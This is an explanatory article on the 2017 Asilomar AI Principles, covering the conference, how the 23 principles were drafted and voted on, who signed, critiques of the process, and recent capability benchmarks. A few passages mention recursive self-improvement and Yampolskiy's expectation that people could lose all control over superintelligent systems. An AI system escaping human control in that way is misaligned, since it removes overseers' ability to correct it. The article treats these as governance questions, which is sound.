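# The 2017 Asilomar AI Principles and their provisions on superintelligence

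## The conference, the principles and the terms they use

The Asilomar AI Principles are 23 short statements about how people should research, build and govern artificial intelligence. They came out of Beneficial AI 2017, a conference that the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit, held in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California. Most of the principles cover topics such as research funding, privacy, transparency and autonomous weapons. The last five, Principles 19 to 23, appear under the heading "Longer-term Issues" and concern AI far more capable than any that existed at the time, including superintelligence.

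The principles are soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct but that no court or regulator can enforce. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers said only that they hoped the list would start a vigorous discussion and supply "aspirational goals".

### Terms

The long-term principles rely on a handful of terms that the document does not define. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks; in 2017 many people called it "human-level AI". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. A system that did most office work as well as a competent professional would count as AGI, but not as superintelligence if it could not outperform the best mathematicians, engineers and strategists. Press coverage of the conference confused the two terms. Big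 Think, for example, described superintelligence as AI far beyond the brightest human and then called it AGI. The 23 principles refer to "advanced AI" and, once, to "superintelligence", but never use the term AGI.

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successors, and each improvement helps make the next. For example, a system that found a better way to train AI models could produce a successor more likely to find the next improvement. The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis that this process would make capability rise very fast. Recursive self-improvement might not have that effect, since each improvement might be harder than the last, or slow experiments and scarce hardware might limit its speed. Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI a "takeoff", and disagree about whether it would be fast or slow.

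An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could overthrow would qualify even if everyone survived it. A disaster that killed millions but left humanity able to recover would be catastrophic but not existential, which is why Principle 21 mentions both kinds of risk.

### From Puerto Rico to Asilomar

Five people founded FLI in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, Viktoriya Krakovna, who went on to do AI safety research at DeepMind, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The institute works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially AI.

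Its first conference brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists one session each on the economy, on how and when human-level AI might arrive, on the intelligence explosion, and on law and ethics. The speakers in the third session, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk.

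FLI circulated an open letter among the participants and made it public on 12 January 2015. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, described it as a call for the "robust and beneficial development" of AI, signed by leaders in academia and industry. An accompanying twelve-page list of research priorities divided the technical problem into verification (did the engineers build the system right?), validity (did they build the right system?), security, and control (if they built it wrong, can they still fix it?). A second letter, on autonomous weapons, followed. According to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, Musk gave FLI $10 million in 2015. By 2017 the institute had enough grant-holders to fill a workshop of their own.

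The 2015 letter asked for research, but the Asilomar conference had a more ambitious aim. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) cautiously describes this aim as discerning the AI community's shared vision for AI, "should it exist". Geneticists had met at the same venue in 1975 to discuss the dangers of their own work.

### The programme and the people

*Beneficial AI 2017*, FLI's own record of the meeting, lists a workshop for FLI's grant recipients from 3 to 5 January, followed by the conference, which opened with a reception on the evening of the 5th and ended after lunch on the 8th (Conn, 2017).

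The workshop, held at Asilomar before the main conference, was the more technical of the two. Grant-holders reported on value learning (getting AI systems to infer what people want), verification, safe self-modification, control and governance. A panel on recursive self-improvement, the subject of Principle 22, discussed the question "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff?". A five-person "red team", including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed what could go wrong with AGI.

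The conference had five half-day sessions, in much the same order as in Puerto Rico.

| Session | Subject | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 6 January, morning | Progress since 2015 in AI, economics and law | Erik Brynjolfsson, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell |
| Friday afternoon | How automation can raise prosperity without costing people their income or purpose | Andrew Ng, Jeffrey Sachs, Eric Schmidt, Daniel Kahneman |
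| Saturday 7 January, morning | Whether, when and how human-level AI will come, and how to make AI robust | Demis Hassabis, Ray Kurzweil, Yann LeCun |
| Saturday afternoon | "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" | Shane Legg, Nick Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn, Elon Musk |
| Sunday 8 January, morning | Law, policy and ethics | Martin Rees, Kate Crawford, Sam Altman, Francesca Rossi |

Participants worked on the draft principles in breakout groups, for which the organisers set aside two hours after lunch on the Friday and the Saturday.

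The scientific organising committee had seven members: Brynjolfsson and Tegmark of MIT, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google, Rossi of the University of Padova and IBM, Russell of Berkeley, and Selman. All seven had served on the 2015 committee for Puerto Rico. The other four members of that committee were Murray Shanahan of Imperial College and DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. The three founders still spoke at Asilomar.

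The sponsors were Musk, Tallinn, the investor Alexander Tamas, the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker) and the Center for Brains, Minds, and Machines, a research centre at MIT. Most of the money came from people and organisations with a declared interest in the dangers of advanced AI. Tallinn had co-founded FLI and was funding several other groups that study existential risk. Tamas had set up an AI safety fellowship at Oxford in 2011, and Open Philanthropy ran a grant programme for technical safety research.

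The Future of Life Institute's captions to the group photograph and its list of those who missed the picture name more than 150 people. The institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) includes biographies of researchers and executives from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Amazon and Baidu. Other attendees included the heads of the American Civil Liberties Union and of the US intelligence community's research agency, the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division, a former UN disarmament chief, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt. Organisations that study catastrophic technology were also well represented. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017), all three founders of the Cambridge centre gave talks or sat on panels.

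The guests were less varied by country, although the principles they produced end by invoking "all humanity". The psychiatrist Scott Siskind, who attended, described them on his blog as mostly Americans and Europeans (Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI*). He wrote that while discussing how to prevent an AI arms race, participants realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. Exceptions included Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo and Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu.

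### The afternoon on superintelligence

The three-hour session on Saturday afternoon covered what would probably happen if someone built human-level general AI, and what people could do in advance to make a good outcome more likely. Legg, Bostrom and Tallinn gave talks. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre he directed, Bostrom spoke about how the problem of controlling an AI system interacts with that of governing the people who build it, and about how openly developers should work. FLI released recordings only with each speaker's approval, and Conn links to slides and video for Bostrom and Tallinn but to nothing for Legg.

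Tegmark then moderated a panel of nine: Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk, Hassabis, Russell, Selman, Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. The panellists answered his opening question in turn, each saying "Yes" until Musk said "No". Metz wrote that the audience laughed because everyone knew Musk thought superintelligence was both possible and very dangerous.

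Reports differ on what the nine had agreed to. In Metz's account, the question was whether superintelligence is possible. In The Next Web's *Stephen Hawking thinks AI will cure disease if it doesn't kill us* (2017), it was whether superintelligence is *likely*, with "it's complicated" as a third permitted answer, although the article's opening describes the question as one of possibility. These questions differ substantially, because a person can think superintelligence is consistent with the laws of physics and still doubt that anyone will build it. The unanimity is also weak evidence of what the conference as a whole thought. Of the nine, Musk and Tallinn were sponsors, and Russell and Selman were on the organising committee. The best-known sceptics present, LeCun and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had instead sat on the morning's panel about human-level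 AI.

Big Think reported that the panellists' answers diverged after the first question. Musk expected that an AI as smart as the most inventive human would overtake everyone within days. Kurzweil thought that people would argue for years over whether a given system was AGI, then realise that it had been around for a while. Harris argued that people who relax because superintelligence is 50 or 100 years off are assuming they know how long it takes to build it safely, which nobody does. Musk named two conditions for a good future: a fast connection between brains and computers, and AI that anyone can have, since a small group with sole control of it could become dictators. Principle 23 addresses a similar concern about who holds power.

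On a second panel, Amodei, Legg, Krakovna, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Stefano Ermon of Stanford and Richard Mallah of FLI discussed the technical research agenda.

Superintelligence divided AI researchers in 2017. Most of those at the Puerto Rico meeting had guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, according to Futurism's *What is AI?*, while some experts still thought it was centuries away. Etzioni told an audience in March 2018 that worrying about superintelligence was "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. All of these opinions predate the general-purpose language models of the 2020s.

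Siskind wrote that one of the best-received talks at the conference was about "breaking the taboo" on AI safety. It included a story about a postdoc who hid his interest in the subject from his professor, then learned that the professor was hiding the same interest from everyone else. Siskind thought the organisers had been shrewd to place a single afternoon on superintelligence among sessions that nobody would be embarrassed to attend. In his view, the event made it common knowledge that everyone valued research on aligning AI with human goals, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". He was sympathetic to the project, so his remark is relevant to how far the principles can be read as a record of consensus.

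### The 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles in three parts. Each principle has a short title followed by a sentence, and the second principle also includes sample research questions. At least 90% of the participants surveyed supported each principle.

Principles 1 to 5, "Research Issues", call for research aimed at beneficial intelligence, funding for work on how to keep AI beneficial, exchange between researchers and policy-makers, a culture of cooperation and trust, and an end to corner-cutting on safety by competing teams.

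Principles 6 to 18, "Ethics and Values", make up more than half of the document. They cover AI safety, the ability to find out why a system caused harm, explanations for automated decisions in court, designers' responsibility, privacy and liberty, shared benefits and prosperity, human control over what to delegate to machines, and avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

Principles 19 to 23, "Longer-term Issues", come last:

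- Principle 19, Capability Caution: since there is no consensus, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI.
- Principle 20, Importance: advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and deserves planning, care and resources to match.
- Principle 21, Risks: efforts to plan for and reduce the risks of AI, above all catastrophic and existential ones, must be in proportion to their expected impact.
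- Principle 22, Recursive Self-Improvement: AI systems built to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly raise their quality or number must be under strict safety and control measures.
- Principle 23, Common Good: superintelligence should come into being only in the service of widely shared ethical ideals, and for the benefit of all humanity, not of one state or organisation.

The second and third groups overlap. Principle 10, on assuring that the goals of "highly autonomous" systems align with human values, and Principle 17, on the power that comes with control of "highly advanced" systems, would both fit under the longer-term heading. Principle 5, on racing, applies at least as much to a contest for superintelligence as to one over self-driving cars. The last five principles differ from the rest because each had to win support from people who disagreed about whether its subject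 would ever exist.

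## How the wording was agreed and who signed

### From a long list to 23 principles

The principles began as a much longer list of views on how people should manage AI, which the organisers compiled before the conference from reports on the technology's opportunities and dangers. They looked for overlaps and simplified the list into a draft set of principles. Then they surveyed the people coming to Asilomar, asking for improvements and additions. According to the Future of Life Institute, the answers went into "a significantly revised list" for the meeting.

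At Asilomar, small breakout groups gave detailed feedback on this list. They improved some principles, proposed several new ones, and in several cases produced competing versions of a single principle. The organisers then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle. The published list contains 23 principles with at least 90% support.

Participants could change the text, but the organisers had the most influence over it because they chose which reports to read, which views to merge and which suggestions to adopt. FLI's account of the process does not name the reports. In Conn's *Patrick Lin Interview* (2017), Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference, mentioned earlier sets of principles from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE (a professional body for engineers).

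The groups had two two-hour sessions, which would have allowed only about ten minutes for each of the 23 final principles even if they had discussed no others.

Siskind, who blogs as Scott Alexander, described one of these sessions on Slate Star Codex. He thought most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", such as that the benefits of AI should go to everybody. Watching brilliant people debate them reminded him of sensory deprivation experiments, in which people with too little to perceive start to hallucinate. Friends at other tables described reactions ranging from eye-rolling to intense emotional investment, and his girlfriend reported that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". His own table was calmer. Its moderator, a Harvard philosophy professor, explained the moral idea behind each suggestion, encouraged debate, and led the group to what seemed in hindsight the obviously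 correct answer.

Siskind wrote to entertain, and he knew about the other tables only secondhand. The conference also discouraged guests from reporting who said what, so he named none of the people arguing. But his story fits FLI's account of competing versions, which the groups would not have produced if they had agreed about everything. It also suggests that the moderators mattered, because a table might send back two wordings unless a persuasive moderator could bring everyone round to one.

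### What a 90% bar selects for

As an invented example, suppose that 100 people vote on two versions of a principle. The strong version is "No company may build a self-improving system until an outside body has approved it", and it gets 82 votes. The weak version is "Companies should take great care with self-improving systems", and it gets 94. If a principle needs 90% support, only the weak version goes into the document. Yet at least 76 people must have voted for both, and all of them might have preferred the strong version. A high threshold therefore favours wording that very few people object to, even though it may be nobody's first choice.

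The rule also gives a small minority a veto. If 150 people vote, 16 objectors can remove a principle by bringing support down to 89%. At Asilomar, those 16 could have been researchers who thought superintelligence was a fantasy, researchers who thought the draft was too timid, or employees worried about what their companies would have to do.

Wording can win agreement because people read it differently. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that he agreed with Principle 19, on avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, because as a scientist he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which he considered a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might use AI to kill. Roman Yampolskiy of the University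 of Louisville endorsed the same principle because he wanted researchers to prepare for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and to assume that AI will become as capable as it possibly can. FLI presented both men as signatories, though they disagreed about what researchers should work on.

The 90% threshold was still a reasonable choice, because the organisers wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision, and a list that a fifth of attendees rejected would not have been one. Other meetings at Asilomar have used different rules for different purposes. A 2025 summit marking 50 years since the geneticists' conference produced 27 "entreaties" on the governance of biotechnology, which needed the endorsement of at least 10% of attendees, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. With a threshold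 that low, a demanding proposal can pass alongside another that contradicts it. In April 2026 another conference at the same venue, on AI in nuclear and biological security, issued its own "Asilomar Principles", which have no connection with FLI's 23. The secretariat adopted that text itself after deliberations among more than 100 experts, according to Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*.

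### Ninety per cent of whom?

FLI gives the figure as a share of "the conference participants", but a survey counts only the people who answer it. In another invented case, 130 people attend a conference, 100 answer the survey and 92 of them support a principle. Support is then 92% of respondents but only 71% of participants. The principle would need 117 votes to reach 90% of participants, but only 100 people answered.

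Some people at Asilomar may not have answered the survey. Conn lists 16 who missed the group photograph on the Friday morning, including Musk, Altman, Ilya Sutskever and Larry Page. Some of them may have arrived later or stepped out of the room, but a guest who came for a single session could easily have missed the survey too.

The 90% figure also applies to each principle separately, so it does not mean that 90% of participants agreed with the whole document. If there were 100 voters, exactly ten might object to each of the five long-term principles. If the same ten people objected every time, 90 voters would support all five, but if ten different people objected to each, only 50 would. Across all 23 principles there could be 230 objections, enough for every voter to have rejected at least two. The figure is therefore compatible both with near-unanimity about the whole list and with nobody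 supporting all of it. Near-unanimity is far more likely, given how mild most of the principles are, but the 90% figure alone does not establish it.

FLI's account of the process does not give vote counts for individual principles, which would settle much of this. It also includes no response rate, no rejected drafts and no count of the principles that fell short. Readers can infer how the rule tends to affect strong wording, but they cannot compare Principle 22 or 23 with rejected versions, or find out whether there were any.

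### Why people signed

Lin told Conn that he signed because he saw FLI's list as "something like a meta-analysis" of the principles several groups had published in the previous year. His reasoning had little to do with superintelligence; he thought the field needed someone to consolidate the earlier proposals and pick out the best, rather than another set. He called the principles ambitious and thought they were heading in the right direction, though they would take work to clarify.

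Lin then went through several of the principles and found a problem with nearly every one. Principle 21 requires efforts "commensurate" with a risk's expected impact. Lin asked whether that meant the risk's probability, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. The last is an expected-utility calculation, and he worried that enormous harms would "break the math". His example was a catastrophe that would affect everyone in the world but had a probability of 0.000001%. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, that comes to 75 expected deaths. Counting the future generations who would never be born makes the number far larger, and a very remote possibility can then outweigh ordinary dangers that kill people every year.

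Lin also argued that Principles 1 and 14, in using the words "beneficial" and "benefit", implicitly adopt consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its results. Engineers find it natural to weigh pros and cons like this. But consequentialism might approve of severely harming a few people if everyone else gained enough, whereas a theory based on rights would forbid it. He made a similar complaint about Principle 23, which relies on "widely shared ethical ideals". Someone would have to find out what those ideals are and, if there is no common set, decide whose to follow.

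Lin's practical objection to the culture of cooperation in Principle 4 was that there was no AI community to cooperate. Doctors, lawyers and architects need training and licences and have codes of ethics, while anyone who can write code can work on AI, even without a degree. He doubted that a profession without clear boundaries could adopt a professional code. He concluded that norms were much better than nothing, but that if they were the main line of defence, "we're going to be in for a rough ride". He added that he would have been more optimistic a year earlier, before the 2016 American election.

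Lin's interview shows that an informed person could sign while believing that several of the central terms had no settled meaning. Signatories also cared about different parts of the list. FLI published comments from nine of them with its account of the drafting, and six discussed present or near-term subjects. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of deep learning, chose shared prosperity because he thought people in a more equal world would be less likely to misuse AI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales worried about armies fielding "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Only Weld, Yampolskiy and Kay Firth-Butterfield, the director of AI-Austin, commented on a long-term principle, and Firth-Butterfield said of Principle 20 that AI would bring profound change even before it was "advanced". FLI picked the excerpts, so the proportions are weak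 evidence about signatories as a whole, but the comments do make it hard to treat a signature as a sign of concern about superintelligence.

### Who had a vote

FLI decided whom to invite, and only those people could vote. Blue and Hogan (2024) mainly object to this in *Getting democracy wrong*. They compare the AI conference with the 1975 geneticists' meeting, from which it took its venue and, in their view, its model of governance.

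That earlier meeting brought together about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists. Researchers had already agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and the participants had to work out how to resume them safely. They recommended physical and biological barriers to contain new organisms. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned those recommendations into rules for the research it funded. Paul Berg, the biochemist who led the effort, credited its success to a narrow agenda focused on plausible risks that technical experts could do something about.

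Critics have long objected that the narrow agenda was also the problem, because it let experts decide which questions counted and everyone else had to accept the answers. Blue and Hogan report that many of the original organisers came to a similar view. When they met again 25 years later, joined by philosophers, lawyers and officials, the attendees agreed that the 1975 model no longer suited biotechnology. Opinion had become too polarised for consensus, and scientists' commercial conflicts of interest undermined their claim to regulate themselves.

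The point about commercial interests applies more strongly to AI in 2017. Staff from Google, DeepMind, Facebook and OpenAI attended the conference and had a say in the principles for their own industry. Berg's condition for success was missing too, because the AI participants did not have one technical question to answer, and they disagreed about whether superintelligence was a plausible risk.

Other parts of the critique are weaker. Blue and Hogan put attendance at more than 1,000, while FLI's own lists contain a little over 150 names. They also describe the principles as a way of promoting longtermism, which they define as a belief system focused on protecting people in the distant future from catastrophe. That description fits the last five principles and the interests of several sponsors, but it fits the other 18 poorly, since most of those deal with matters such as privacy, court decisions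 and who gains from automation. The guests were not all technologists, as the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the director of Human Rights Watch's arms division also spoke at the conference. Even so, the wider public had no part in the drafting and could comment only after publication, when FLI opened a moderated comment thread for each of a series of articles on the principles. The rules in the Future of Life Institute's *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invite polite disagreement but include no procedure for changing the principles.

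### Counting the signatures

Once the list was public, anyone could sign it through a form on FLI's website. The published totals are as follows.

| Date | Signatures | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January 2017 | Over 1,500 | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk |
| 2 February 2017 | "Thousands" | Future of Life Institute, newsletter |
| Undated | 3,542 (1,200 AI and robotics researchers, 2,342 others) | Future of Life Institute, text below the principles |
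| Latest total | 5,720 | Future of Life Institute, list of open letters |

The last two figures appear on the same web page because FLI updated the total at the top but not the numbers in the text below. Writers who cite the page can therefore give different counts.

AI and robotics researchers made up about a third of the 3,542 signatories at the earlier count. Another 2,178 people have signed since, bringing the total to 5,720. By comparison, FLI's 2015 letter on autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures, and its 2023 letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments has 31,810.

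FLI's page gives 11 August 2017 as the publication date, but more than 1,500 people had already signed the principles by the end of January. FLI has not explained the date, but it probably comes from the way the institute catalogues its letters. The same catalogue dates a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons to 6 June 2018. The World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018) says the organisers released the pledge at a conference in Stockholm, which took place that July. The catalogue's date for the pledge is therefore about a month early, so a cataloguing error could also explain why the date for the principles is six months late.

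The post that describes the drafting has a similar problem. It is dated 18 January 2017, but it calls the principles "one of the most influential sets of governance principles", a judgement nobody could have made ten days after the conference. The newsletter of 2 February also quotes the post on how inspiring the organisers had found the meeting, but that passage is no longer there. FLI evidently rewrote the post later, so its description of the survey and the 90% bar may not be the original wording.

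### The names

The most famous signatories were Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Both advised FLI, and Hawking is not among the people whom FLI lists as attending. Besides Bengio, Walsh, Weld, Yampolskiy, Firth-Butterfield and Lin, the institute's interviews identify four more people who signed:

- Anca Dragan, who worked on robotics and human-compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley
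- Guruduth Banavar, IBM's chief science officer for cognitive computing
- Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova
- Stefano Ermon of Stanford

All of them signed as individuals. Banavar's signature and Rossi's did not commit IBM to anything.

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and a co-founder of OpenAI, spoke at Asilomar, as did Dario Amodei and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Conn's record of the event shows that all three attended, but it is not evidence that any of them signed the principles, and none is among the people FLI interviewed as signatories.

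A missing name is even harder to interpret. An attendee who disliked the long-term principles could vote against them in the survey, decline to sign, or sign and explain the reservation, as Weld did. FLI published reservations from people who signed, but it did not list those who declined or give their reasons. This matters for guests who had other priorities, such as Etzioni, who thought fears of superintelligence were overblown, or Kate Crawford of Microsoft Research, who studied discrimination and accountability in systems already in use. If such a person's name is absent, the reason could be an objection to one sentence, an employer's policy, a dislike of open letters, or a failure to get round to filling in the form. The form also covered all 23 principles at once, so a person who accepted 18 and rejected five could not record that on it.

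The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now checks the email address behind every signature it publishes, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only after contacting the person directly or finding a public statement that they signed. FLI describes these checks on a recent page about its letters in general, and it may not have applied all of them in early 2017. The page for the principles also gives an address where people can report that their name appears in error. Such checks help keep out impostors, but they do not confirm that a person listed as an AI researcher is one.

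The 5,720 signatories were self-selected, so they are not a representative sample of AI researchers or any other group. People who disliked the principles could only decline to sign, and there is no count of those who read them and decided against them. The total therefore cannot be used to calculate a rate of support.

FLI's totals for the Asilomar Principles have no breakdown by country, so they do not show how many people signed in China, Russia or elsewhere outside the West. For the weapons pledge, by contrast, the World Economic Forum reported signatories from 90 countries. Siskind had noticed how few contacts the conference participants had in China and Russia, and he used his post to ask AI scientists there to get in touch. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Cambridge centre and attended the conference, said he looked forward to "more partners from around the world" joining the conversation.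 FLI later offered the principles in Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Korean and German.

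## The principles on capability limits, importance and catastrophic risk

Principles 19, 20 and 21 concern how people should think about and prepare for advanced AI, whereas Principles 22 and 23 set conditions on building it. Principles 19 to 21 all passed the 90% vote at Asilomar, but their wording leaves out so much that two people could do opposite things and both claim to follow them.

### Who has to do what

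| Principle | Who has to act | Verb | Undefined terms | Possible breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19, Capability Caution | "we" | "should avoid" | "strong assumptions", "upper limits" | Planning on the firm belief that AI will never pass some level |
| 20, Importance | Nobody named | "could" for the forecast, "should" for the duty | "advanced AI", "commensurate" | Too little care, given how much AI could change |
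| 21, Risks | Nobody named | "must" | "catastrophic", "expected impact", "commensurate" | Too little effort, given the size of the risk |

Principle 19 is the only one of the 23 with "we" as its subject, and "we" could mean the people at Asilomar, AI researchers or everybody. Principles 20 and 21 do not specify who should act. Principle 20, for example, states only that advanced AI "should be planned for and managed". Other principles are more specific, such as Principle 5, which is about "teams developing AI systems", and Principle 9, which is about designers and builders. A government, a company and a university could each endorse Principle 21 and expect the other two to do the planning and mitigation.

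Only Principles 13, 21 and 22 use "must". The duty in Principle 21 is weaker than that word suggests, because people "must" make efforts in proportion to an expected impact that they estimate themselves. A company that estimated the impact of its systems at zero could do nothing and still comply.

A breach of Principle 19 would be fairly easy to recognise, for example if a health ministry based a 20-year staffing plan on the assumption that AI will never read scans better than a radiologist. Showing a breach of Principle 20 or 21 would require an estimate of the stakes, a record of the effort and an agreed ratio between the two. The document contains none of these, although some AI companies later set their own risk thresholds.

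### Three claims about limits

Readers easily confuse three claims about the future of AI:

- Nobody should assume an upper limit on what it can do.
- Superhuman AI is possible.
- Superhuman AI is near.

Principle 19 is only a caution against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. It is not a prediction that AI will reach any particular level. Similarly, if doctors disagreed about the longest possible human life, a pension fund would be unwise to assume that nobody will ever live past 125. The fund could avoid that assumption without believing that anyone will reach 150, let alone one of its present members.

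In FLI's commentary *How Smart Can AI Get?*, Conn (2017) goes further than the principle, writing that until there is concrete evidence, "it's safer to assume that there are no upper limits". Taken literally, this is itself a strong assumption about upper limits. It makes more sense as a rule for planning, just as an engineer can design a dam to survive the worst flood in a thousand years without predicting that flood.

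The signatories whom Conn interviewed drew different lessons from the principle. Stefano Ermon thought it was better to play safe, because people a century ago could hardly have imagined the present. Guruduth Banavar of IBM did not want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Francesca Rossi, also of IBM, saw no upper limit to how much AI could help people make decisions and solve problems, and favoured systems that augment human intelligence over systems that replace it.

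The principle's opening words, "There being no consensus", give its reason for caution, which would disappear if researchers came to agree on a ceiling. Before the conference, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed experts on when machines would reach a high level of intelligence. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

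Prominent researchers still disagree about the prospects for human-level AI. Fortune (2026) reported from Davos that Demis Hassabis expected human-level AGI in five to ten years, while Yann LeCun thought the industry's main method would never get there. Yoshua Bengio said that progress towards intelligent machines had exceeded his expectations and that some people were still in denial about it (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*).

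### Planning for the worst case

Yampolskiy compares AI safety with cryptography. Someone who designs a code assumes that the attacker knows the method and has enormous computing power, because a code that survives such an attacker will also survive a weaker one. In Conn's *Roman Yampolskiy Interview* (2017), he argued that AI researchers should likewise prepare for maximally capable systems. If they do so and are wrong, "we will still be in great shape", but if they prepare for modest AI and are wrong, they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

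Preparing for the worst case makes sense only if it takes few resources or is useful even when the worst case doesn't happen. A cryptographer who assumes a stronger attacker may only have to use a longer key. A field that assumes maximally capable AI has to commit money, careers and political attention. The worst case is also poorly defined, since an AI system without any limits could defeat every safeguard and would give engineers nothing to design against. Yampolskiy himself told Conn that he expected people to lose all control over superintelligent systems. If he is right, preparation might achieve little when it matters most, except perhaps to buy the time he hoped to gain.

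In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, Weld said he had been "a little bit torn" about signing because some of the principles seemed much more important than others and the list did not reflect that. He thought many of them applied equally to biotechnology, big data or pesticides, so a list about AI alone implied that AI was the greater worry. He also thought Principle 19 hinted at an imminent danger, and said a number of people at the workshop did believe in that danger.

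Weld expected superhuman intelligence at specific tasks long before superhuman general intelligence, and noted that computers already played chess and Go better than people. He thought the immediate danger from a system depended less on its intelligence than on what it could do and what constrained it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could not hurt anyone, but a much less intelligent automated system had lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. He wished the conference had spent more time on such systems, and on methods for machines to explain what they had learned.

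One reply is that Principle 19 gives no date, so a person could sign it while expecting superhuman AI in 300 years. But Weld objected to what the principle implies, not to its literal meaning. Similarly, if a sign beside a frozen lake says not to assume the ice is thick, most walkers will think it is thin.

A better reply is that much of the work overlaps. Weld said that doctors would need explanations from a diagnostic system long before anyone needed them from AGI, and that engineers had to learn how to constrain powerful autonomous systems well before AGI arrived. Research on explanation or constraint would help with both near-term systems and AGI. But some near-term problems don't overlap with long-term ones. Income support for people who lose their jobs to automation does nothing to make a superintelligent system safe, and the two compete for attention. A later article from Brookings,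 a think tank, makes a case similar to Weld's, arguing that AI might pose extreme risks one day but that more urgent harms should come first, especially when researchers have limited resources. Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he applauded support for AGI research but was worried about the balance between long-term and near-term work.

### What benchmarks show about limits

Test results from 2025 and 2026 show how quickly an assumed limit can fail.

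ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules by acting. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best AI system scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. The foundation measured 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and, using the foundation's standard set-up, 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. Astra scored 99.9% with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working context, so the result depends partly on the software used with the model.

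FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI maintains. The best score was about 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a task can be, based on the time it takes a skilled human, for a model to complete it half of the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's test tasks could not reliably measure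 anything longer.

Scores rose above the 5% of July 2025 within 14 months, so that figure was not the natural limit of machine mathematics. This supports Principle 19's advice against strong assumptions. It does not establish that AI has no upper limit, because a benchmark score can only show that any limit lies above it. The tests also favour tasks with answers that a computer can check, so high scores don't show how well a system would run a hospital ward or repair a roof.

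### LeCun and the limits of language models

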